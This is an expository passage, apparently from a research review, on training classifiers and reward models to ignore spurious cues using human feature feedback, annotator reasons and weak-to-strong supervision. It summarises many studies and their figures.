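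Group labels also make training sensitive to mistakes in the class labels. In a digit task where 0.5% of the images broke the correlation, mislabelling 0.1% of the images lowered GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 56.9%. A mislabelled image usually looks like an exception to the correlation, because its background goes with a different class from its label, so GroupDRO gives it the extra weight meant for real exceptions.

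### Asking people what the data leave out

Masks and heatmaps deal with features that are visible in the input, but the relation between a cue and the answer can also depend on something that nobody recorded. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, give the example of a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. The relation may break down among smokers, who are less often obese but have more heart disease. If the data don't include smoking, no mask can refer to it. (Megha Srivastava, who led this study, is not the Srivastava who led the work on Crome.)

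The researchers showed crowd workers each training example with its label and asked what else might explain the label. A program converted the free-text answers into vectors, giving similar explanations nearby vectors. The researchers then trained the model to minimise its loss on the worst-performing group of examples, where examples in a group have similar features and similar explanations. The trained model uses only the original features, so new examples don't need explanations.

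In one experiment, a tenth of the training digits were upside down, another tenth were partly covered, and all the test digits were upside down. Workers described what had happened to each of 4,000 images, without a list of possible answers. The method reached 48% accuracy with these descriptions, compared with 52% with the true transformations and 43% for ERM. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the images, accuracy fell to 42%, so the improvement came from the content of the descriptions. The workers' task was easy because they could see that a digit was upside down.

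The other experiment used records of police stops in New York. The model used details such as "furtive movements" to predict whether a stop led to an arrest. Four fifths of the training stops were in Manhattan and the rest in Brooklyn, and all the test stops were in Brooklyn. Workers suggested reasons for each outcome, such as drug activity or a racist informant. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62%, about half the improvement that the true locations gave.

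Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether the explanations contained information about location. A simple model guessed the borough correctly 61.3% of the time from the recorded features, and 64.8% of the time when the words of the explanations were added. But the workers had seen whether each stop led to an arrest, and adding only the arrest outcome to the features gave 65.9%. The explanations may therefore have reflected the outcome rather than any knowledge about Brooklyn. The shuffling test doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between explanations and outcomes.

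### Reviews of other products

All of the tests above used a cue the researchers knew about. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, tested highlighted passages without choosing a cue. They trained language models to classify 1,200 film reviews as positive or negative, after people had marked the phrases that showed each reviewer's opinion. The test data included tweets and reviews from other sources, which differ from the training reviews in many ways at once.

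They used the highlights in two ways. In the joint method, one model predicts both the label and which words were highlighted. In the extraction method, one model picks out the relevant words, and a separate classifier predicts the label from those words alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with BERT first and ELECTRA, a later language model, second.

| Test data | Labels only | Joint method | Extraction method |
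|---|---|---|---|
| New film reviews from the same collection | 85.9 / 93.2 | 89.9 / 91.8 | 90.4 / 93.1 |
| Film reviews edited to reverse the opinion | 89.3 / 91.6 | 91.6 / 93.7 | 87.5 / 91.5 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 77.6 / 73.2 | 79.3 / 74.0 | 75.6 / 77.2 |
| Amazon product reviews | 78.1 / 72.8 | 83.5 / 75.5 | 92.3 / 84.2 |
| Tweets | 70.6 / 67.5 | 73.2 / 72.5 | 68.6 / 66.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 86.8 / 79.0 | 85.7 / 84.6 | 91.6 / 94.7 |

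For ELECTRA, the highlights did not improve accuracy on new reviews from the same collection, but the extraction method raised accuracy on Yelp from 79.0% to 94.7%. Testing only on the original collection would have missed this gain. The extraction method did not help on tweets, and the joint method gave smaller but more even gains. Highlights also raised the accuracy of a simple word-counting classifier from 55.7% to 74.8% on Yelp and from 50.9% to 68.7% on Amazon.

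With the joint method, a quarter of the highlights often worked about as well as the full set. ELECTRA reached 84.5% on Yelp with highlights for 25% of the reviews and 84.6% with highlights for all of them. On tweets, BERT did better with a quarter (77.8%) than with the full set (73.2%). Katakkar and colleagues suspect that the smaller share happened to balance the two training goals better. They tested smaller shares only with the joint method, so it isn't clear whether a quarter would also be enough to get the extraction method's larger gains.

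Highlights did not help in the same way with natural language inference, the task with sentence pairs. With the joint method, BERT gained almost four points on pairs in which people had revised one of the sentences but lost about two points on pairs from another collection. ELECTRA's score on that collection, an average of precision and recall, fell from 86.5 to 81.9 with the joint method and to 77.1 with the extraction method.

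### Why highlights helped in one task and not the other

Katakkar and colleagues suggest that the highlights were less selective in the inference task. Annotators had marked 80% of the different words in the inference data at least once, compared with 21% in the film reviews. A word such as "amazing" usually indicates a positive review, but "dog" can be evidence either that one sentence follows from another or that it contradicts it. Knowing that annotators marked "dog" in one example is therefore of little use to a model on others.

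The evidence for this explanation is weak. It comes from only two datasets, which also differ in other ways. Film reviews are long, with many words annotators have no reason to mark, while inference pairs are a sentence or two long. The share of words marked "at least once" also grows as people annotate more examples. A better test would keep the task the same and vary how selectively people highlight, which Katakkar and colleagues did not do.

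Their own figures allow a partial check. If the highlights help by teaching the model which words to rely on, the gains should be largest where those words reappear with the same meaning. The Yelp results fit this explanation, because 78% of the marked words appear there and 65% of those keep the label they usually had in training. But on Amazon, the extraction method added 14 points for BERT and 11 for ELECTRA, even though only 46% of the marked words appear there and fewer than half of those keep their label. Single sentences from film reviews had more of the marked words than Amazon, and the words kept their label more often, but ELECTRA gained only four points on them and BERT lost two.

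Another of their findings may explain more. In the inference data, the two sentences of a pair share more words when one follows from the other. Overlap, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences combined, averaged 0.25 for these pairs and 0.16 for contradictions. Among highlighted words alone, the averages were 0.30 and 0.09. Word overlap is therefore a stronger correlated cue for a model that concentrates on the highlights than for one that uses all the words. The intended feature is a relation between the two sentences, which highlighting words can't express.

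A conflicting result from a 2021 study by Joe Stacey, Yonatan Belinkov and Marek Rei, which Katakkar and colleagues cite, also counts against the vocabulary explanation. The study used human explanations to guide which words the classifier attends to, and this improved inference models on both familiar and new data. If highlights can help with inference when training uses them differently, then a high share of marked words doesn't make them useless.

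### Supplied pairs and an invariance penalty

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) comes closest to a three-way comparison of an invariance penalty, augmentation and human feature information. Its method gives the model a small set of counterfactual pairs, such as the same digit in red and in green. Each training step first makes the model's internal representations of the two versions more alike. The model then learns from the ordinary examples, but with smaller updates if too many pairs still get two different predictions.

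On the coloured digits with the colours reversed, accuracy was 16.1% with ERM, 66.9% with IRM, and 73.1% with an augmentation method that changes the colours. Surner and colleagues' method reached 72.8% with 1,208 pairs, about the same as a model trained on grey images, and 67.6% with 40 pairs, about the same as IRM. However, they copied the figures for the other methods from the original publications and tuned their own method on part of the shifted test data, so the methods didn't have the same tuning or the same amount of human work.

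They also used a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background, so the background always predicts the bird type. Using 124 image pairs that each showed the same bird on both backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 86.3%. The best method that used human-drawn boxes around the birds reached 56.1%. This is strong evidence that human feature information can rule out a cue that always matches the label in training, although the pairs also gave the model its only examples of birds on the wrong background.

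The pairs did less well on CelebA, where an image-editing program had to change a person's gender but leave the hair colour alone. The edits often changed other things too. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, well below GroupDRO's 88.9%. When a program can't change the cue without changing other things, labels for the cue may be more useful than altered images.

### The missing trial in reward learning

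No published trial appears to compare feature feedback with an invariance penalty on the same reward-learning task with equal budgets. Hwang and colleagues compared ReCouPLe only with training without reasons and with another method that uses reasons. Moya and colleagues compared different ways of choosing ties. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests a reward model that learns from labelled comparisons in one domain and unlabelled examples from another. The task was to pick the odd one out among five foods. When four of the five were always fruit in training, "not a fruit" was a perfect cue. Training on the labelled domain alone often did no better than guessing on other foods, while the new method learned the intended rule. The study did not include a comparison with human feature information.

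Results from separate studies can't fill this gap, partly because researchers usually test a method on cues it can handle. IRM beat ERM in all nine planted-cue tests in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, where the cue varied between environments by design. Surner and colleagues' pairs did best where a program could change the cue exactly. GroupDRO and EIIL are poor substitutes for an invariance penalty. GroupDRO only improves the worst group's loss, and SpuCo's version of EIIL also uses GroupDRO for its final training. Classification accuracy doesn't show what happens when a policy searches for behaviour a reward model overrates.

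The human effort each method requires is also hard to compare. Nine minutes of yes-or-no answers, a mask for every image and a record of who made each comparison are different kinds of work, and few of these studies measured how long they took. The coloured cubes would be practical for a direct trial. Researchers could treat the tasks as environments and give each method the same comparisons and the same amount of annotators' time. A second version with the same colour pattern in every task would show how much human information adds when the invariance penalty cannot use differences in colour pattern between tasks.

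## Studies of people's mistakes and blind spots

Anyone running a direct trial would also have to decide who supplies the feature information. In the cube experiments, a program always gave the correct reason. But people make mistakes, and different mistakes affect the trained model differently. The table shows four of them in the box problem, where size is the intended feature and colour is the cue.

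| Mistake | Example | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a cue | The boxes also differ in gloss, and nobody mentions it | It can still rely on gloss |
| Naming an intended feature as irrelevant | Someone marks size instead of colour | It stops using size and relies more on colour |
| Marking the wrong place or extent | A mask over the red paint also covers the edges of the box, or misses half of the paint | It loses evidence about size, or keeps part of the cue |
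| Giving a reason that was not the real one | Someone picks a box because it is red but says "because it is larger" | It learns the stated reason |

If people miss a cue, their feedback can leave the model worse off than no feedback, because removing one cue can shift the model's reliance to another. Lamparth and colleagues found such a shift when they penalised length. If people wrongly mark an intended feature as irrelevant, the training data may not reveal the mistake when the correlated cue matches the answer perfectly.

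A false reason for a choice can sometimes help a reward model learn what a person wants. Someone who wants the larger box may pick it partly because it is red and catches the eye, but mention only size. A reward model fitted to that reason would be closer to what the person wants than one fitted to the real causes of the choice. But if the person does want red boxes and still mentions only size, the model learns a preference that the person doesn't have.

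### Looking for an unknown cue with explanations

People can only name a cue if they know about it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether software that explains a model's predictions helps people discover cues they didn't know about, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 participants to judge dog-breed classifiers. About a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter knew nothing about machine learning.

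Some of the classifiers relied on a planted cue: a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check this, the researchers added the cue to pictures that lacked it. The classifiers that relied on the cue switched to its associated breed more than 85% of the time, while the others did so less than 10% of the time.

The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible cues and did not warn the other. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions.

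- A heatmap highlights the pixels to which the prediction is most sensitive.
- Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as floppy ears. Someone has to choose each concept and collect example pictures of it.
- A ranking lists the training pictures that influenced the prediction most.

Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend using the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

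| Explanation | No warning, sound classifier | No warning, cue-based classifier | Warning, sound classifier | Warning, cue-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who were not warned did not reject the cue-based classifiers, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only participants who saw concept scores rejected them, and Adebayo and colleagues report this success only for the visible cues, the tag and the stripes.

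Even without a warning, all three explanations lowered people's median rating of the cue-based classifiers from 4 to 3. With heatmaps and concept scores, that was one point below the sound classifiers, the same gap as in the group that had both a warning and concept scores. The warning made that group more critical of both kinds of classifier, which took the cue-based ones below the midpoint. But a slightly lower rating is of little use as feature feedback, because feedback such as a mask or a reason has to identify the cue.

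Separate measurements show why heatmaps can mislead. The researchers scored how similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, with 0.5 to 0.7 counting as moderate similarity and more than 0.75 as high. For dog pictures with a tag, four heatmap methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 when it ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the classifier used it. When the classifier relied on blur in X-rays of hands, the heatmaps largely missed it, scoring 0.13 to 0.21, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag.

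These results also cast some doubt on the yes-or-no answers in Xuan and colleagues' method, because people give them by looking at heatmaps. The method still improved worst-group accuracy, so heatmaps can be useful when the cue is a visible background.

Concept scores gave fewer false alarms, but they test only the concepts somebody has thought of. If nobody tested the tag, the scores for the other concepts looked much the same whether or not the classifier relied on the tag. Ranking training pictures has a similar weakness, because someone has to start from a picture that contains the cue. Automating the choice of concepts didn't solve this. A program cut pictures into segments and tested each one, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

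### Looking for an unknown cue among a model's errors

People did much better when they could compare a model's errors with its correct predictions. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) gave 26 non-experts an interface for making this comparison.

1. It shows pictures from one class, with those the classifier got right on the left and those it got wrong on the right.
2. The person completes a sentence about what the misclassified pictures often contain, for example "water".
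3. CLIP, the model pretrained on images and text, sorts the pictures by how well they match the phrase. The interface then shows a score for how well the phrase separates errors from correct predictions, and the person can try again.
4. A program splits the training pictures of that class into those that match the phrase and those that don't. It then retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimise the loss on whichever part has the higher loss.

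Participants took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. The table lists average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. All the classifiers used the same pretrained network.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 96.0 / 63.4 | 95.4 / 31.1 |
| ERM with balanced classes | 95.2 / 48.6 | 93.4 / 65.8 |
| Clarify, mean over non-experts | 84.1 / 69.8 | 93.2 / 83.6 |
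| Clarify, best non-expert | 90.7 / 82.5 | 92.9 / 88.8 |
| GroupDRO, with cue labels | 88.1 / 81.3 | 91.8 / 89.2 |

On CelebA, a few words from an ordinary participant helped almost as much as labeling the cue in every picture. On Waterbirds, the gain was smaller, and average accuracy fell by 12 points. The gain also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so some participants probably didn't help at all.

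The results are somewhat optimistic because they use each participant's best phrase by worst-group accuracy, which nobody can measure without labels for the cue. In practice, people would have to rely on the interface's own score, which was often highest for a different phrase.

Lee and colleagues list all the phrases. Many name cues the researchers already knew about, such as "forest", "water" and "men". Others describe the class itself ("birds"), an intended feature ("wings") or something unrelated ("been generated by ai"). Some participants noticed only conspicuous things, such as a large object. A mistake probably does less harm in a phrase than in a mask. If someone enters "wings", the classifier has to work well on birds with and without visible wings, but it may still use wings as a feature.

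Participants also found that the classifier often failed on dark blond and bleached hair in CelebA, which the researchers had not known. Lee and colleagues count these as new spurious correlations. But the task is to recognise blond hair, so shade is close to the intended feature, and the failures may have more to do with where the class begins and ends than with a spurious cue.

The two studies' results are compatible because the participants had different information. Clarify's users knew from the start that the classifier had a fault, and they saw many examples of it next to pictures without it, so their task was to spot a difference between two sets of pictures. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to decide from explanations whether there was a fault at all, and half of them did not know what to look for. The cues also differed, since water, trees and men are easy to see and name,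 while a blurred background is not.

Clarify's advantage depends on labelled pictures in which the cue misleads the model. The original box data contain none, so the interface could help only after someone had collected comparisons with large blue boxes or small red ones, and those comparisons would already expose the cue.

The researchers also used the interface themselves on ImageNet and found 31 cues. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining with these phrases raised average accuracy on the harder part of each class from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. An automatic method often suggested words that describe the class itself, such as "goat" for a bighorn sheep. Retraining with its words lowered accuracy on the harder pictures from 45.2% to 44.3%. This suggests that human judgement still added something,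 although these users were experts who had built the interface.

### Judging candidate cues one at a time

People may recognise a cue that they couldn't think of themselves. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, extracted candidate cues from a network trained to resist small changes to its input, because the units in such a network often respond to something people can recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five units that contributed most, which gave 1,160 class-feature pairs.

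Five crowd workers judged each pair. They saw the five pictures that activated the unit most strongly, heatmaps of those pictures, and altered versions that exaggerated what the unit responded to. They also saw the definition of the class and three example photographs. Each worker then said whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence.

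Singla and Feizi called a feature spurious if most workers chose a separate object or the background. They found 160 such cases among the 1,160 class-feature pairs, across 93 classes, including fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. A program then extended the judgements to 65 pictures per feature, and a second crowd study confirmed that the heatmaps showed the same thing about 95% of the time. A few minutes of human work can therefore produce masks for many pictures.

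The answers are majority opinions, and there is no independent record of the truth to check them against. The question's definition of spurious also includes useful context, such as an animal's habitat, which Gao and colleagues deliberately kept. Someone would still have to decide which of the 160 features a model should ignore.

Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their approach may miss cues that don't occupy a specific region of an image, such as a person's gender or race. Xuan and colleagues' heatmaps have the same limitation with colour and lighting.

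In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs were spurious, across 357 classes. They argue that people can't anticipate a model's cues unaided, because nobody can look at a million pictures at once and a model may use different patterns from a person. A single list of irrelevant features for the whole dataset would be wrong, because whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. For example, water is a spurious cue for otters but an intended feature for lakeshores.

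Wang and colleagues' work also suggests a partial remedy for cues that aren't confined to one part of an image. In CelebA, the heatmaps for some units showed only that they responded to faces instead of hair. The researchers then compared the pictures that activated each unit most with those that activated it least, and found that the people in the two sets differed in race. The classifier may therefore associate brown skin with brown hair. As in Clarify, comparing two sets of pictures revealed the cue. But the researchers found it themselves, so it is unclear whether crowd workers would have noticed it.

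### Masks in the wrong place or of the wrong size

Even when people know the cue, they may mark it badly. Researchers have mostly studied this mistake by corrupting correct masks with a program.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) strengthened Ross and colleagues' slope penalty in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. Their version varies the masked pixels around each training image and penalises the steepest slope it finds, instead of only the slope at the image. They tested it on digits and skin images with a small patch in one corner that indicated the label, and corrupted the masks in four ways.

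- Enlarging the mask did the most harm, because it also suppressed intended features.
- Shifting it slightly, so that it covered only part of the patch, also lowered accuracy.
- Moving it far from the patch did harm too, especially on the skin images, which had larger masks.
- Shrinking it had very little effect.

Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the quality of masks matters more than their number. Their method worked well with masks for only a fifth of the training examples. The results suggest that an annotator who is unsure where a cue ends is safer marking too little than too much, at least with this kind of penalty.

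They also found that the masks may have mattered less in earlier studies than it seemed. At first they reduced the number of masks but left weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, unchanged. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay, however few masks remained. They suspect that weight decay either produced most of the robustness or was essential to it. Smoothness penalties had a similarly large effect in the experiments with walking robots and off-road driving.

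Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six ways of using masks. Their pictures of digits and clothing had a grey square in one corner, and its shade indicated the label during training. Four methods penalise the model for using the marked pixels, and measure that use by gradients, a heatmap, second derivatives or each region's calculated contribution. Another rewards the use of pixels marked as relevant, and the last adds copies of the pictures with the marked pixels randomised.

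The researchers simulated three kinds of feedback. Correct masks covered the whole intended area, incomplete masks covered only its top half, and arbitrary masks covered a small rectangle outside both the object and the square. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a model without feedback, which scored 78.9% on digits and 58.3% on clothing.

| Method | Digits: arbitrary | Digits: incomplete | Digits: correct | Clothing: arbitrary | Clothing: incomplete | Clothing: correct |
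|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, slopes | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Penalty, heatmap | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| Penalty, second derivatives | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| Penalty, contributions | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
| Reward for relevant pixels | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| Randomised copies | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

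Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete feedback as nearly as good as correct feedback. That fits the results for the slope penalty on digits, but the heatmap penalty lost nearly half its benefit, and augmentation with randomised copies lost most of its benefit. If only the top half of the square is randomised in a copy, the bottom half keeps its original shade, so the cue still predicts the label. Marking too little is therefore much riskier with augmentation than with most of the penalties.

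Arbitrary masks contain no useful information, so they should have no effect. With second derivatives, they ruined the model. With the penalty on contributions, they helped almost as much on digits as correct masks did, so the improvement depended little on what the masks marked. A gain after feedback is therefore weak evidence that the feedback was good, unless the researchers also test meaningless feedback. The arbitrary masks were also only a mild mistake, because they didn't cover the object. Ghitu and colleagues' enlarged masks better show the harm of marking an intended feature.

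The same study shows how retraining can reveal a missed cue. In real skin photographs, where coloured patches appear only next to harmless lesions, penalising the patches barely changed accuracy on photographs without them, though the slope penalty halved the share of the patch area that a slope-based heatmap highlighted, from 33.2% to 16.6%. The corrected model's heatmaps then highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible cue that the researchers had not known about. This supports Ross and colleagues' suggestion to mark a cue, retrain the model and look again.

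Checking a model only with the kind of explanation used to train it can make a correction look more complete than it is. After correction with the slope penalty, slope-based heatmaps of the digits no longer highlighted the square at all, but another explanation method still highlighted 32.1% of its area. That highlighting may have been a false alarm, since accuracy had fully recovered.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

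Methods such as ReCouPLe ask people why they made a choice, which assumes that they know. A 1977 experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson casts doubt on this. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that did not exist.

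*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a related test using the kind of comparisons that reward models learn from. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from an AI system. For four of each person's pairs, the page that asked them to explain their choice showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they chose. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

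Some participants then gave reasons that fitted only the swapped answer. One had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. Others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice, or made remarks too vague to match to either answer. Reasons given after unnoticed swaps were similar to genuine ones in length and timing, so a quality check based on those measures would not have caught them.

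The experiment shows that people can sincerely justify a choice they did not make, but annotation platforms don't normally swap answers, so the reasons people ordinarily give may still be accurate. The page also showed only one answer, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred. Keeping both answers in view while people explain their choice might prevent many of these mistakes.

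Wu also randomly swapped labels in reward models' training data. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points in the smaller of two models. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 30%, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Careless choices can therefore make a reward model rely more on a cue, while ordinary accuracy may barely fall.

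Annotators' choices may themselves be unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled preference and form one on the spot. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train language models on preferences.) Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If a person would have answered differently on another day, their stated reason may reflect only their mood or the wording at the time.

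The best evidence on the other side is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these stated weights with weights estimated from the choices.

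The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. Excluding the many participants who had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate about the weights than the participant was, so participants were not just inferring the weights from their own choices. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes into a decision than about the weights.

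This partly fills the gap left by Peng and colleagues' mushroom study, in which participants received the reward function in advance. People can often say what mattered to them when the possible features are few and clearly listed, but Morris and colleagues asked only about listed attributes. In the stocking experiment, the real influence was something nobody mentioned, and a confident tone or the length of an answer could sway an annotator in the same way. Listing such features would at least prompt annotators to consider them, while an open question about why they chose an answer requires them to notice the influence themselves.

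## Evidence on tasks beyond people's competence

Morris and colleagues' participants could report what mattered to them because they understood homes and films. People understand some of the work that AI systems now do much less well, and may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Whether their feature feedback is still useful depends on which of three abilities they lack. The table uses a chest X-ray with a small tag in the corner that identifies the hospital as an example.

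| Ability | Question | Someone without medical training |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the answer | Does this patient have pneumonia? | Cannot tell |
| Naming the reason | What in the picture shows it? | Cannot tell |
| Recognising an irrelevant cue | Is the hospital's tag a sign of pneumonia? | Can say no |

People can reject a cue even when they can't judge the answer. For example, if one hospital treats more patients with pneumonia, a classifier can do well by reading that hospital's tag on chest X-rays. A person who can't check the diagnoses still knows that the tag isn't part of a lung.

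Feature feedback from non-experts helps only when ordinary knowledge is enough to judge whether a feature is relevant. A faint line beside the lung on an X-ray may be a sign of a collapsed lung or just a fold of skin, and only someone who can read X-rays knows whether it matters. People also can't reject an irrelevant cue, such as a tag in the image, until someone points it out.

### A cue that no one can see

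In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They measured AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. On data from sources not used in training, the networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists widely believe that people can hardly do this at all, but a test of radiologists would be stronger evidence than this belief.

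The researchers knew which attribute they were looking for but couldn't find out how the networks detected it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65, while the image networks scored above 0.95. A filter that left no recognisable anatomy lowered the networks' performance only slightly over a wide range of settings, and they usually performed almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that heatmaps had highlighted, the AUC was still at least 0.67.

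Nobody could draw a mask over such a cue, and nobody knows how to write a program that randomises it without altering signs of disease. It is even harder to locate than the blur that heatmaps failed to reveal in Adebayo and colleagues' X-rays. But people can say that race should not influence a diagnosis. Where hospitals record race, a method can use those records as group labels, or train a representation to be independent of them, as Ng and colleagues do. The hardest case is a cue that people can't see and no one has recorded.

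The study shows that the images contain information about race, but not that a diagnostic model uses it. Also, not every pattern that experts can't see is a correlated cue. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes earlier work in which networks predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays, which could help reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. A rule that discarded every pattern experts can't see would also discard the ones those networks used.

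### Teaching experts what a stronger system knows

People's competence can change. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. They searched its network for directions that correspond to plans, and kept those that another AI system could learn and that contained information missing from human games. They then selected positions to illustrate each one. Four grandmasters took part in a three-step study.

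1. They solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. They saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and part of its calculations.
3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Every grandmaster improved, and the total number of puzzles solved rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The numbers are small, there was no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played another, perhaps because they fell back on familiar strategies.

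In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing one square, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had put the bishop on its natural square but called the idea clever after seeing the calculations. The player's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four. On another concept, valuing space above material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected its move in a puzzle afterwards.

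The study tests whether experts can learn intended features, not whether they can reject misleading ones, because it involved no correlated cue. But it suggests how rejection could fail. An expert filling in a relevance mask for the first puzzle might well have left out that pawn's exact square, on which the sacrifice depends. Schut and colleagues think human rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, affect which concepts players consider relevant. AlphaZero's wins also provide an outside check on what it teaches. In a field without such a check, a system could teach experts its own correlated cues.

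### Strong models trained on weaker supervisors' labels

Another possibility is that people's imperfect labels are enough, because a capable model already has some grasp of the intended task. *Weak-to-strong generalization* experiments test this with a small model in the role of the person. The small model labels the data, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

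(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 64%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 0.2 of the gap.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced the idea and found that strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. They recovered more than 20% of the gap on standard language tasks, even with very weak supervisors. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model, the closest case to reward learning, they usually recovered only about 10%.

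Whether a supervisor's mistakes are random or systematic matters more than how many there are. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 X-rays and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, about four fifths of the labels are right for every kind of X-ray, and a strong model can learn the right answer for each. But if the supervisor labels by reading the hospital tag, and the 200 mistakes are on X-rays where the tag misleads, then the labels follow the tag on every X-ray, and a strong model that fits them has learned to rely on the tag.

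Recent theory supports this distinction. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that in linear regression, the student copies the supervisor's errors in the directions the student learns and filters out noise in the others, while the supervisor's blind spots limit how well the student can do. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the most accurate supervisor may not be the best, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that with plentiful data, a student corrects weak labels early in training, but that further training can undo some of the benefit.

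Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that had learned a known cue. Supervisors and students were pretrained image networks, and the datasets included Waterbirds, where 5% of the original training images break the correlation between bird type and background. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, the student did better if more of its own images broke the correlation. When the supervisor had trained on the original data, the student still beat it if the student's images had the same imbalance, but with the same supervisor, the student did worse as its images became more balanced. Extra pictures of landbirds on water help the student little if the supervisor labels them as waterbirds.

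Without needing labels for the cue, they retrain the student on the examples about which it is most confident, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 21% in relative terms. When the supervisor was biased, the confident examples included fewer of the images that broke the correlation. The method thus helps partly by discarding the examples that would be most informative if correctly labeled.

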